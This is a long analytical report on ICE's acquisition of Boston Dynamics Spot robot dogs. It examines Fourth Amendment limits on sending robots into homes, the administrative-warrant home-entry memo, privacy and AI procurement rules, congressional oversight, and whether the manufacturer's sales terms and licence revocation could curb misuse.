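Experts disagree about whether to worry that people will be too comfortable with the robot dog or too disturbed by it. Lipton told Kelly that she was wary of the "affectionate framing" of calling the machine a dog, which could make people comfortable with another piece of police technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who studies robotics, thought people had good reason to find robots disconcerting, and that overusing them would "further dehumanize police to the public" and damage the ties officers depend on.

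They could both be right about different people. Someone who knows Spot from its dance videos may find it charming at a football stadium, while someone who meets it in a dark hallway may be terrified. The Massachusetts trooper who drove one into the Hyannis siege thought it stunned the gunman. That helped police, but the same reaction in a flat full of children would be harmful.

These opinions, from two specialists and one operator, can't show how common either reaction is. Public protest is only slightly better evidence. The people who spent an hour speaking against the robot in Los Angeles had chosen to attend a council meeting, and the people angry in New York were partly angry about the police budget. Neither group is a fair sample of its city's residents, let alone of the people most likely to meet a robot at home.

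Reactions to city police would also be a doubtful guide to immigration enforcement. People often call the police and may welcome a robot that goes in ahead of an officer when a neighbour has a gun, but hardly anyone calls ICE to their own home. A family facing deportation may not understand the robot's English instructions or know that it is unarmed, and an officer can mistake people who run or hide in fear for people who are resisting. A useful experiment would have to include immigrants and measure whether residents understood and followed the robot's instructions, as well as whether they approved of it. It would also need to compare the robot with an officer at the door, since Mejías's experience suggests that armed officers can be terrifying even without a robot.

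Calo told Kelly that robots could be valuable in situations that police had "specified in writing in advance", because nobody wants officers to risk their lives needlessly. ICE has mentioned tunnels and other dangerous places in general terms, but it hasn't published a list of situations in which its officers may send a robot into someone's home.

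## What rules and which overseers govern ICE's use of the robots?

With no such list, the firmest limit on sending a robot into a home is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It protects "the people", not only citizens. Jimmy Percival, DHS's general counsel, argues that immigrants without legal status get weaker protection, but the Supreme Court has never ruled that way and most lower courts reject the argument, according to Just Security's *DHS Warrantless Home Entry Memo’s Fourth Amendment Problem*. No reported decision appears to apply the amendment to a police robot dog, so lawyers must reason from rulings about officers, animals and simpler devices.

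### What an ICE warrant allows

Police normally need a judge's warrant to enter a home, unless a resident consents or there is an emergency such as a threat to life. To get a warrant, they must swear to facts that show probable cause, which means a good reason to believe the search or arrest is justified. A judge decides whether the evidence is good enough because an officer who wants to make an arrest is not neutral.

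ICE mostly enforces civil law, since being in the country unlawfully is not in itself a crime. Congress therefore lets it make arrests with administrative warrants, which ICE supervisors sign. Courts have accepted these warrants for arrests outside the home. ICE can ask a judge for a warrant when it suspects a crime, but the administration complains that Congress has provided no way to get a judge's warrant in a purely civil case. Just Security replies that Congress may not have wanted officers to enter homes over civil violations.

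For years DHS's position was that an administrative warrant didn't authorise officers to enter a home. Michael Chertoff, then its secretary, said so in a letter to a senator in 2007, and ICE's basic training repeated it in 2021, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone*. On 12 May 2025 Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, reversed the policy in a memo to all staff. It allowed officers to use Form I-205, a warrant of removal, to enter the home of someone with a final deportation order. They had to knock, announce themselves and give people a reasonable chance to open the door before using force.

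ICE staff had to read the memo in front of a supervisor and hand it back without taking notes, according to Protect Democracy's *DHS’s Home Entry Memo violates the constitutional rights of immigrants and citizens* (2026). The memo became public in January 2026, after whistleblowers gave it to Congress.

The government's best point is that a final order usually follows a hearing before an immigration judge. But immigration judges work for the executive branch, so the hearing isn't the independent check that a warrant is supposed to provide. The government also has a little case law. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas wrote that *Abel v. United States*, a 1960 Supreme Court ruling, "indicates" that officers may enter on an administrative warrant, although the officers in the Texas case hadn't entered a home. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, thinks the memo is probably wrong but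 not frivolous.

Other courts have ruled against ICE. On 11 January 2026, agents with only an administrative warrant used a battering ram to break down Garrison Gibson's front door in Minneapolis while two children were in the house. Judge Jeffrey Bryan ordered Gibson's release and ruled that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment, according to Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *ICE Memo on Home Entry Without Judicial Warrants Raises Alarm* (2026). A federal court in California has also concluded that these warrants don't authorise home entry. These rulings came from individual trial judges and don't bind courts elsewhere.

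Markwayne Mullin, the current Homeland Security secretary, promised at his nomination hearing to overturn the memo's policy, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. In a letter to Blumenthal on 8 May, Mullin (2026) wrote that ICE had not rescinded the memo but that he had "paused" home entries with an I-205 while he assessed the policy.

The government offered the court nothing about the pause except Mullin's four-sentence letter. Judge Tanya Chutkan, who is hearing a challenge by Gibson and other Minnesota residents, wrote that this left the court to speculate about how the pause worked, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gibson Brown v. Mullin*. A pause can also end abruptly. In July, Mullin halted ICE traffic stops after several shootings, and President Trump overturned the order almost at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump overturns temporary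 pause on ICE traffic stops, source says* (2026).

A second challenge, *Greater Boston Latino Network v. Noem* in Boston, is further along. Judge Julia Kobick refused to give the government three extra months to respond and later scheduled a hearing for 23 November 2026 on whether to set the memo aside or dismiss the case. The docket listed no ruling on the memo by late October (Pollard, 2026).

The reasoning behind the memo is still secret. Gill (2026) reported in *DHS Refuses to Release Email Justifying Warrantless Entry by ICE* that the reasoning was in an email from an ICE lawyer, which DHS released with the analysis blacked out. Gill is suing for the full text, so her account is not neutral, but the redactions are real and prevent the public from checking the argument.

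### Sending the robot through the door

Sending Spot into a home would almost certainly be a search, even if no officer followed. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), police in Washington, D.C. pushed a spike with a microphone through a shared wall until it touched a heating duct, and listened to the people next door. The Supreme Court ruled that they had intruded on the home although no officer had entered it, and a 34 kg robot would be a much larger intrusion than the spike.

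ICE would therefore need the same justification for the robot as for an officer: a judge's warrant, consent or an emergency. The Hyannis siege was plainly an emergency. Officers merely considering a flat "tactically uncertain" is not, because almost any unfamiliar flat would fit that description. An I-205 should not justify a robot's entry any more than an officer's. ICE could argue that Mullin's pause applies only to officers going in, which his letter does not rule out, but that argument would be weak after *Silverman*.

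The tunnels ICE has talked about raise fewer privacy problems because nobody lives in them. But smugglers sometimes dig them from inside houses, and officers would need legal authority to enter the house before sending the robot down.

A valid warrant also has limits. Under *Payton v. New York* (1980), a judge's arrest warrant lets police enter the suspect's own home if they have reason to believe the suspect is there. *Steagald v. United States* (1981) requires a separate search warrant to look for the suspect in anyone else's home. According to the complaint in the Minnesota case, agents with an administrative warrant broke into the Salguero family's house before dawn, looking for a relative who didn't live there. They pointed rifles at the father and handcuffed him and one of his daughters. Using a robot might have made the raid less frightening, but the agents would still have been searching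 a house where the relative didn't live.

One resident of a shared flat can usually let police into the common rooms, but under *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) that consent doesn't override the refusal of another resident who is present. A resident could also agree to let the robot "have a quick look" without knowing that it can record everything and zoom in on a letter. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood by the exchange, and no ruling seems to have applied that test to a robot's cameras.

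Officers who are lawfully in a room may use what they see in plain view, but that rule may not cover what a robot's camera picks up by zooming in. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police who had entered a flat because of a shooting moved a turntable to read its serial number, and the Supreme Court treated that as a separate search. ICE would compare zooming in on a phone screen across the room to looking carefully, since nothing is touched. A defence lawyer would compare it to moving the turntable, because either way the officer learns something that wasn't visible from where they stood. Courts may split on this.

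### Looking in from the doorstep

Two Supreme Court rulings, both decided 5–4, cover most of what a robot might do outside a front door. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents across the street from a home in Oregon used a thermal imager and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing cannabis. The Court ruled that police conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

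In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch, where it signalled that it smelled cannabis. The Court ruled that a porch counts as part of the home. Visitors have unspoken permission to walk up, knock, wait briefly and leave, but not to bring a trained dog to look for evidence. Three of the five justices in the majority would also have relied on *Kyllo*. Justice Elena Kagan compared the dog to a stranger on the porch looking through the windows with very powerful binoculars, a comparison that also fits Spot with a zoom camera.

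Under these rulings, ICE would almost certainly need a judge's warrant to have a robot stand on a porch and scan the windows, or take thermal pictures of the walls. Spot's thermal camera can't see through walls, but neither could the imager in *Kyllo*, so that limit doesn't help ICE. It is harder to say whether ICE would need a warrant for a robot that only accompanied an officer to the door while the officer knocked. The same is true of a robot filming from the pavement through open curtains with an ordinary lens, which police may generally do themselves.

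Both rulings also depend on what is normal, and that can change. Thermal cameras that clip onto a phone are now cheap, so ICE could argue that they are in general public use. In July, The Next Web watched Boston Dynamics test Spot as a parcel courier that walks from the van to the doorstep. If such deliveries become common, a robot on the porch will no longer be unusual in itself, but a courier would still have no reason to film the living room.

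ICE also faces limits on approaching homes. In *Kidd v. Mayorkas* (2024), a federal judge in Los Angeles relied on *Jardines* to rule that ICE officers can't use a visitor's permission to approach a home when they intend to arrest someone. A DHS regulation quoted by Hagens Berman, a law firm in the Boston case, also bars officers from entering the area immediately around a home to question people about their immigration status without a warrant or consent. But the regulation doesn't specify that a judge must issue the warrant, and ICE could argue that a robot with a camera isn't questioning anyone.

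People in apartments have less certain protection, because courts disagree about whether the shared corridor outside a front door is protected like a porch. This matters because Spot has the best chance of opening a door in a corridor.

### Filming a street or a protest

Police may generally watch and film what people do in public, including with a robot's camera. The main exception is long-term tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone-location records. A robot with a 90-minute battery can't follow anyone that long. Combining its footage with pictures from many other cameras might eventually raise the same problem, but no court has applied *Carpenter* to a robot in this way. It is also unclear whether running a face search on lawfully recorded video counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment.

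The First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, gives protesters only limited help. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue over Army surveillance of political activity if their only complaint was that it discouraged them from speaking. Someone in Emily's position has a better claim because she can point to officers who singled her out and frightened her, which a person filmed in a crowd of thousands usually can't do.

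Constitutional law therefore gives people the most protection from ICE's robots inside their homes and the least at demonstrations. A rule against filming protests would have to come from ICE or Congress.

### Privacy paperwork

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new technology that collects identifiable information about the public. A privacy impact assessment should explain what the agency collects, why, who receives it and how long the agency keeps it. Advocates asked ICE almost exactly these questions. An assessment gives outsiders a written commitment to compare with what officers do, though it doesn't forbid anything.

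No published DHS assessment appears to cover ICE's robot dogs. ICE could argue that an existing assessment for other cameras or for its case files is enough, or that it only needs an assessment if it saves the video. The first argument is plausible for footage that ends up in a case file, but those existing assessments wouldn't cover who may send a robot with a camera into someone's bedroom.

The Privacy Act of 1974 is stronger in some ways because it gives people a right to see and correct records about themselves, with large exceptions for law enforcement. But it covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so Mejías, the asylum seeker from Chicago, would have no rights under it. The act also applies only to records that an agency retrieves by a name or another personal identifier, so a video filed by date and address may not be covered until someone links it to a person.

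One clause that could matter at demonstrations restricts agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the records are relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. ICE would no doubt say that its records qualify. A citizen could challenge that claim in court, but only after learning that the record existed.

DHS also adopted a directive on facial recognition in 2023 that required testing for accuracy and bias and barred officers from taking enforcement action based on a face match alone. DHS seems to have removed the directive from its website in 2025 without clearly telling the public whether it is still in force. Until the department confirms that it is, the directive is a poor basis for predicting what ICE will do with footage from a robot.

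### Does a driven robot count as AI?

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who use it and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and that deadline had passed when ICE ordered its robots, so the rules were fully in effect.

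These rules probably cover Spot even when a person is driving it. Their legal definition of AI is broad and includes systems that perform tasks requiring human-like perception or physical action, whether or not a person oversees the result. Spot picks its own footholds and steers around obstacles, and Boston Dynamics has used machine learning in its walking software. But the definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and parts of Spot's software work that way.

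It is less clear whether the robot's software is *high-impact* AI. An officer who decides what to do from live video relies on the picture, not on the software that moves the legs. But the rules presume that AI is high-impact when it moves a robot around people in settings such as housing or law enforcement and could seriously injure them. A robot that can't detect a toddler behind a door comes fairly close to that description. ICE's officials could still rebut the presumption, and DHS's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

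The question would be much easier to answer if ICE added live facial recognition, since the rules specifically list biometric identification by law enforcement. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. DHS compiled its 2025 inventory before ICE bought the robots, so the next one will be the first to show whether ICE thinks the robots belong in it.

### State and city rules

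California and New York City have the kind of rules that critics want for ICE. AB 481, a 2021 California law, requires police to get approval from an elected body, in public, before they acquire certain equipment, including remotely driven ground vehicles. Police must also publish a use policy and report annually on the equipment. The Legal Aid Society invoked New York City's 2020 POST Act over Digidog.

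Neither law covers ICE, because both apply to state or local agencies. Amending them to name ICE wouldn't help much. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has stopped states from controlling the federal government's operations. A city council's power to refuse a robot for its own police department therefore doesn't extend to one that ICE buys with federal money.

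States have more control over their own staff and buildings. AB 481 also requires approval when a local police force works with another agency to use covered equipment in its territory, so a California police department would need its council's approval before joining an ICE operation that uses a robot. States can also restrict what footage and records their officers share.

Massachusetts is testing how much further a state can go in restricting ICE. On 23 November its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, sued ICE for making civil arrests in courthouses in breach of a new state law (Betancourt, 2026, *Massachusetts sues ICE for arresting immigrants at courthouses*). Even if the state wins, the ruling might not support state limits on the robots, because a state has a much stronger interest in running its own courts than in choosing ICE's equipment.

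### Courts usually arrive afterwards

Judges have stopped several ICE practices. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell ordered officials in Washington, D.C. to stop making certain warrantless immigration arrests (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Halts ICE’s Use of Warrantless DC Immigration Arrests*, 2025). In June 2026, another federal judge blocked arrests at immigration courts (ABC News, *Judge blocks Trump administration from arresting migrants at immigration courts*, 2026). In both cases, people could describe a practice already in use.

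Suing over the robots before ICE uses them would be much harder than suing afterward. Courts require plaintiffs to show that they have been personally harmed or face a real prospect of harm, and nobody can show that one of perhaps five to eight robots is likely to be sent to their home. DHS is already using a version of this argument against the Boston groups, which it says have not been personally harmed, according to Law360's *DHS Says Warrantless Entry Challengers Lack Injury*.

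Courts can offer only limited remedies after an illegal search. Kerr has warned that judges may rarely rule on the home-entry memo because the Supreme Court has made it so difficult to sue individual federal officers for violating the Constitution. People can sometimes sue the government itself for damages. Criminal defendants can ask a judge to exclude illegally obtained evidence, but under *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that remedy generally doesn't apply in deportation hearings, except perhaps after especially serious violations.

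Detained immigrants can also file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to decide whether their detention is lawful. More than 97,000 have done so since Trump returned to office, according to *DOJ sends attorneys to districts flooded with ICE detention lawsuits* (Deese, 2026). Gibson got out within six days this way. A habeas ruling can free a person but doesn't normally delete a recording, so it would do little for the other eight people in the shared flat described earlier.

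### Money, gloves and Congress

Congress usually controls an agency through its yearly budget. It can cut the agency's money or attach conditions to it, which gives officials a reason to answer its questions. ICE currently has less reason to answer them than most agencies do. *Armed for Violence* (Schiff, 2026) reports that a law Trump signed in July 2025 gave DHS an extra $170 billion for immigration enforcement, detention and border security. Congress added more money for ICE in the summer of 2026.

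Senator Schiff, a Democrat and critic of the agency, found that ICE's contracts for weapons, ammunition and related gear rose from $16 million in 2024 to more than $76 million in 2025. One was a $9.1 million order of rifles and accessories for the Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs, which later bought the robots.

DHS has also relaxed its internal check on spending. Kristi Noem, Mullin's predecessor, had required the secretary's approval for contracts above $100,000. Mullin dropped that rule, and the deputy secretary now reviews only contracts above $25 million, according to Townhall, a conservative outlet. Mullin had a good reason to drop the old rule, which had delayed more than a thousand disaster-relief awards. But neither the robots nor the gloves cost enough to require review under the new rule.

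ICE's plans for electric shock gloves show how little a letter from Congress can do. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE plans to give officers gloves that can deliver painful electric shocks*, ICE disclosed in August that it might spend up to $20 million on the gloves and could open the no-bid process within days. Jenn Rolnick Borchetta of the ACLU objected that officers could shock people with a button press that others might not see. The manufacturer warns against using the gloves on children, pregnant women or people who are only verbally defiant.

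The sixteen senators asked ICE to cancel the glove purchase and to publish how it would train officers and how it would record and review each use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE awards $16.7M contract to buy 6,000 pairs of gloves*. In its notice, ICE had promised "approved policy, training, and accountability standards" without giving details. The notice also allowed officers to use the gloves for crowd control and on people who were resisting only passively.

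ICE announced the award within hours of the senators' letter, but it must have prepared the contract well before then, so the timing isn't evidence that anyone read their arguments and rejected them. The senators had no way to make ICE wait, because they all belonged to the minority, which can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena on its own, and the agency already had the money. Critics of the robots were in the same position in September.

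Lawmakers have had more success when a statute supported them. Annual spending laws protect the right of members of Congress to visit immigration detention centres. DHS still tried to require seven days' notice, arguing that it could enforce the requirement with money from the 2025 law instead. Judge Jia Cobb blocked the requirement in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Blocks Revived Limits on Lawmaker Visits to ICE Jails* (2026).

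### Watchdogs inside the department

The DHS inspector general can investigate ICE without the agency's permission and usually publishes the results, but can only recommend changes. In 2023 the office reported that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had used commercial phone-location data without the required privacy assessments, though most of the conduct it examined was several years old by then. The same assessment requirement now applies to cameras on robots.

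The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties was the more natural place to complain about a robot in the home. It investigated complaints from the public and advised DHS on new policies before they took effect. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's roughly 150 staff. After civil rights groups sued, DHS said it would keep performing the legally required duties, but with far fewer people. Just Security describes the department's internal oversight as gutted. People filmed by a robot can still file a complaint, but they have little reason to expect a prompt investigation.

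### What could change in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, when the members who have been writing letters will be able to issue subpoenas. Raskin (2026) and other House Democrats demanded in February that DHS withdraw the home-entry memo, and Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate's main investigations subcommittee. If the party follows its usual practice, Raskin and Blumenthal will be in line to chair the panels on which they now lead the minority.

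A congressional committee could demand ICE's written justification for buying from RADeCO, the robots' specifications and any rules on their use, including the public policy that NHPR found in Boston Dynamics' sales terms. Officials could still stall, because Congress relies on the Justice Department to prosecute people who defy subpoenas, and that department answers to the president. A committee can sue instead, but such cases often take years.

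Changing the law would be harder. Trump could veto a bill requiring judicial warrants for robots, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A condition in a spending bill is more realistic, because Trump might not want to shut down part of the government over a handful of robots. If Congress restricted only the money in that year's bill, ICE could try to pay for the robots from its earlier funds, as DHS tried to do with the visits. Congress could prevent that by applying the restriction to money from "this or any other Act".

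## Can the manufacturer prevent misuse?

In its current terms of sale for Spot, dated 11 December 2025, Boston Dynamics bans some of the conduct that critics fear and reserves the right to disable a robot. It seems to have written those terms mainly for industrial customers who buy from it directly, but ICE is a federal agency that bought through a distributor.

### What buyers promise

The "Prohibited Uses" that Boston Dynamics lists in clause 5.2 include intentionally using Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, using it as a weapon or to enable one, using it for an illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose, and "unstructured" use in homes. The only penalty in clause 5.2 is loss of the warranty, but in clause 8.2 the buyer also promises not to do these things.

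| Clause | What the buyer must do | What the company can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 and 8.2 | Avoid Prohibited Uses and obey the law | Refuse warranty repairs and claim damages, including for indirect losses |
| 8.4 | Follow the company's ethical principles | Nothing specific |
| 8.5 (US law enforcement) | Publish a use policy before the first delivery and take basic training | Nothing specific |
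| 9.2 | Cover outsiders' claims over injuries or unlawful use | Make the buyer pay |
| 11.1 | Avoid harm, intimidation, weapons, illegal or ultra-hazardous purposes, and unstructured home use | End the software licence and disable the robot |

The company can also refuse to ship more robots to a buyer who breaks any of these promises. Its remedies are weakest for the police-specific clause on publishing a policy. It has no express right to disable a robot because the owner never published one, although it could argue that the licence depends on the buyer obeying all the terms. It also could not claim for indirect losses from that breach, such as damage to its reputation, although it could if a buyer used Spot to hurt someone.

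The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons, but Boston Dynamics sets no minimum standard for any of them. ICE could probably comply by publishing a page that lets officers film anyone they lawfully encounter. Public safety buyers must also prepare a communications strategy for using the robot in public and review it with the company.

Much depends on the word "intimidate", which the company doesn't define. Michael Perry, then its vice-president for business development, turned down a "pretty lucrative" sale to a haunted house that wanted Spot for a jump scare, according to Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*. Yet the company doesn't appear to have objected when troopers at the Hyannis siege used a Spot to corner a gunman and stunned him, presumably because they were trying to end the siege, not to frighten someone for its own sake.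 On that reading, ICE could send Spot towards an armed man, but an officer would break the terms by walking it up to an observer like Emily to scare her off.

The restriction on homes is probably weaker than it looks. Boston Dynamics sells Spot to SWAT teams that send it into flats, so the company is unlikely to call a planned police search "unstructured". Ignoring the arm manual's outright ban on home use would also count as a Prohibited Use, but the company can't disable a robot for that reason alone.

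Oddly, the terms are stricter about some of ICE's least controversial plans. A buyer who wants the company to service its robot loses the warranty by taking it anywhere that would contaminate it with chemical, biological or radioactive material that water and mild soap won't fully remove. This protects the technicians who would have to handle the robot, but it means a Spot could lose its warranty for finding a leaking chemical drum and not for filming a lawful march. Read literally, the ban on ultra-hazardous purposes might also cover inspecting a bomb, which the company advertises as a use for Spot.

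### The ethical principles and the weapons pledge

Clause 8.4 incorporates principles in which Boston Dynamics promises not to "authorize nor partner with" people who want to use its robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems, or in ways that violate privacy and civil rights laws. Much of the principles document describes the company's values, such as curiosity and respect for animals, and it is hard to know how a buyer could breach those parts.

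Boston Dynamics' privacy promise also requires nothing beyond existing law, so its principles would allow ICE to film a demonstration if a court would. On facial recognition, the company only acknowledges that "personal identification algorithms raise questions" about ethics, legality and bias. The LAPD's much stricter rules for its own Spot ban facial recognition.

The company's commitment on weapons is firmer. In October 2022 it signed an open letter with five other robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree), reproduced in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). They promised not to arm their general-purpose walking robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

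The signatories left some room for government work, writing that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Their letter also acknowledges that untrustworthy people could use robots to "invade civil rights", but the companies' pledge covers only weapons, so ICE could point an unarmed Spot's zoom camera at anything without violating it.

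### Do the terms bind ICE?

The terms apply to the "Customer", which Boston Dynamics defines as the person or organisation named on its sales order. ICE bought from RADeCO, a distributor, so the order may well name RADeCO instead. Boston Dynamics has a partner page for the company, *RADeCO, Inc*, but their distribution agreement isn't public. The agreement may require RADeCO to pass every restriction on to police buyers. If it doesn't, ICE could reasonably argue that it never promised Boston Dynamics anything about how it would use the robots.

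Boston Dynamics has a better argument under its software licence. The licence is non-transferable, so RADeCO shouldn't be able to pass its own to ICE with the robot. ICE presumably has a licence from the manufacturer, perhaps one a staff member accepted when setting up the controller. Clause 11.1 would then apply to ICE even if it never signed the terms of sale.

Wriston and Chapin don't mention any limits on use in their description of the contract record, so it doesn't settle the matter. The order itself, with its attachments, would show whether ICE kept, changed or left out the manufacturer's clauses.

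ICE doesn't appear to have published a use policy. Its order ran until 24 November, so it may already have the robots. If it does, and clause 8.5 applies, ICE has missed the deadline in that clause. Boston Dynamics could still insist on a policy, because under its terms it keeps any right it doesn't enforce at first.

The company may also know more about ICE's plans than the public does. It told Kelly that it requires public safety customers to outline exactly how they will use Spot before it ships one. If it applied that rule to a sale through RADeCO, a written outline of ICE's intended uses exists.

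### A seller's terms in a federal contract

When federal agencies buy commercial software, purchasing rules generally require them to accept the seller's standard licence, as long as it meets the government's needs and is consistent with federal law. In *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018), a board that hears military contract disputes decided that a standard licence could bind the Army even though Army officials hadn't negotiated it or seen it before the software arrived.

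The indemnity in clause 9.2 would require the buyer to pay if someone injured by a robot sued Boston Dynamics. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and an open-ended promise to cover someone else's losses does that. The standard clause for federal commercial purchases therefore makes such promises in a seller's licence unenforceable against the government.

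Clause 15.1 sends disputes to courts in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, under Massachusetts law. It wouldn't work against ICE either, because federal law governs claims that the government has broken a contract. A contractor normally has to take its claim to the agency's contracting officer first, and can then go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. Boston Dynamics rejects any conflicting terms in a buyer's paperwork, but agencies have their own clause that puts the government's rules on disputes and legal compliance above a software licence.

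Nothing in federal law stops an agency from agreeing to restrictions on its conduct, such as publishing a policy on a robot's use or not intimidating people with it. But the standard clause also requires a contractor to keep performing while a dispute is pending, which is hard to reconcile with switching off the product. Contracts from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, also bar suppliers from unilaterally suspending a licence when they think an agency has broken its terms, though ICE's order may not include that rule.

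Enforcement is even harder because ICE's contract is with a distributor, RADeCO, rather than Boston Dynamics. In *Avue Technologies v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2024), a software maker tried to enforce its subscription terms against a federal agency that had bought through a reseller. An appeals court allowed the claim to proceed but left open whether the maker had a contract with the government. Boston Dynamics would face the same question before a court considered how ICE had used the robot.

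### In the middle of an operation

Patrick Eddington, the Cato Institute fellow, thinks the contract matters little once officers are in the field. He asked FedScoop's readers to imagine ICE agents using robot dogs to corral migrants they are chasing. The agent with the controller could stop the robot, and the government's network settings would determine who else could connect to it. Lawsuits, official oversight and public pressure would come afterwards. Boston Dynamics couldn't intervene in time, so Eddington says the reassurance in its ban on misuse "collapses almost entirely at the moment of an actual field abuse".

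Clause 11.1 seems to give Boston Dynamics a way to intervene, since it lets the company disable "some or all" of a robot's functions after the worst kinds of misuse. But Perry told Digital Trends in 2021 that nobody at the company could switch a robot off directly. He said the company could instead revoke the licence tied to the robot's serial number, after which "the robot won't be active anymore".

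Perry's explanation is five years old and a little confusing. Digital Trends understood him to mean that a robot without a licence couldn't connect to the company's server for periodic software updates. A robot that only missed its updates would presumably keep walking, at least for a while. Perhaps the robot instead shuts down the next time it connects, if it no longer has a licence. Either way, the process Perry described would take much longer than a chase.

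The company may also be unable to reach a robot remotely. Boston Dynamics confirms in its privacy notice that Spot doesn't need internet access, and the robot would be unlikely to have any in the kind of border tunnel that Terpstra mentioned. The company does require owners to connect the tablet periodically to the robot and then to the internet, which sends the company diagnostic data. The notice doesn't specify how often they must do this or what happens if they don't. It also describes data going to Boston Dynamics but no commands coming back, so it is unclear whether the company could use this connection to shut down a robot.

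The company would have to learn about the abuse before it could disable a robot. The robots send performance reports automatically, but some owners can switch these off, and the reports could look the same for a raid as for a factory inspection. The service logs reveal more, but ICE would decide whether to send them.

Data from RADeCO's additions doesn't have to pass through Boston Dynamics either. RADeCO's Blackstone software sends readings from the hazard sensors to the Android Team Awareness Kit, a phone app that soldiers and police use to share maps and locations, Wriston and Chapin reported. Boston Dynamics would most likely learn of misuse as the public would, from a bystander's video, a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

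Eddington is right about the live operation, but his argument is less convincing for the months that follow. ICE will need spare parts, repairs and software updates, and Boston Dynamics could refuse to supply them without having to send the robots a signal. RADeCO might manage some repairs, and five to eight robots could last a while on a stock of parts. But ICE would struggle to build the large fleet needed for routine use if the manufacturer objected.

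### When the company has objected

Boston Dynamics has turned customers away before a sale, but there is no public record of it disabling a robot that a customer already owned. The New York police, not the manufacturer, ended their contract early in 2021. In a statement posted on Twitter that year and reported by Vice, the company said it checks purchase requests against the US government's list of people barred from buying American exports, but a US agency is unlikely to be on that list.

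The best-known refusal involved a haunted house, though its date is uncertain. Perry told Digital Trends in February 2021 that it had happened two or three months earlier, but he had already described turning down a haunted house in an Associated Press story that the Daily Herald carried in June 2020. Either there were two such requests or he misremembered the date.

In a more relevant case, Semafor reported in May 2026 that Boston Dynamics had abandoned a sale to a police equipment supplier that wanted to fit Spots with stun grenades. The company's ethics committee had approved the deal, partly because the devices might make armed standoffs safer for police, and the terms of sale barred using the robots for protest control. Employees still doubted that the company could control what police did with them, and one recalled a toddler badly injured in his crib by a stun grenade during a raid.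 Several spoke up at a company-wide meeting, and management soon backed out, saying the deal risked undermining the company's pledge on weapons.

The staff's objection was similar to Eddington's, and it worked because Boston Dynamics still had the robots. The case also shows that the company can set stricter terms for a particular customer. It hasn't disclosed whether it asked ICE or RADeCO for a similar ban on using the robots for protest control.

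The company's dispute with MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective, is the clearest test of what it does after a sale. In February 2021 MSCHF fixed a paintball gun to a Spot it had bought and planned to let the public drive the robot around a gallery over the internet, with a new driver every two minutes. Perry said he had earlier suggested having Spot paint pictures with its arm. According to MSCHF, as quoted in The Art Newspaper, the company offered the collective two more Spots for free if it removed the gun.

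Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project and warned that breaking its terms would void the warranty. But Perry told Digital Trends it was "unclear" whether MSCHF had violated those terms and said Boston Dynamics was evaluating its legal options. His answer is surprising because the Associated Press had reported the previous June that people who bought Spot online had to agree not to arm it.

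The event went ahead and ended with Spot failing to work properly, according to The Conversation. MSCHF had told its followers that every Spot contained a "backdoor override", so some of them may have suspected sabotage. Nobody appears to have produced evidence of it, and the robot could have broken down on its own after strangers had driven it around a gallery.

MSCHF had announced its plans in advance and mounted a gun in plain view. If Boston Dynamics couldn't quickly decide whether that broke its rules, it would have far more trouble judging an ICE operation in a dark stairwell, where it might have to determine whether an officer meant to frighten someone.

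### The company's defence

Boston Dynamics defended its sales to police in a blog post, calling Spot a potentially life-saving tool and saying it was proud to support work that would otherwise put a person in danger. It listed search and rescue and structural checks after fires among the uses, and said it continues to educate and support customers after a sale. When Gizmodo asked whether the company's police partnerships contradicted its promises about harm and weapons, a spokesperson pointed to the post.

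That defence has some support, since a robot took gunfire in the Massachusetts case and moved a rifle in the Los Angeles case. If the manufacturer refused to sell to police, they might also buy from one with fewer rules. But these points support selling to police in general more than they support selling to an agency that hasn't published a policy on how it will use the robots.

In its principles, Boston Dynamics promises "appropriate measures" if someone uses its products for harm. The company didn't respond when WBUR asked what happens if a customer violates its terms or principles, according to the report that NHPR carried. It explained licence revocation in 2021, but it is unclear whether revocation still works and whether the company would use it on a federal agency.

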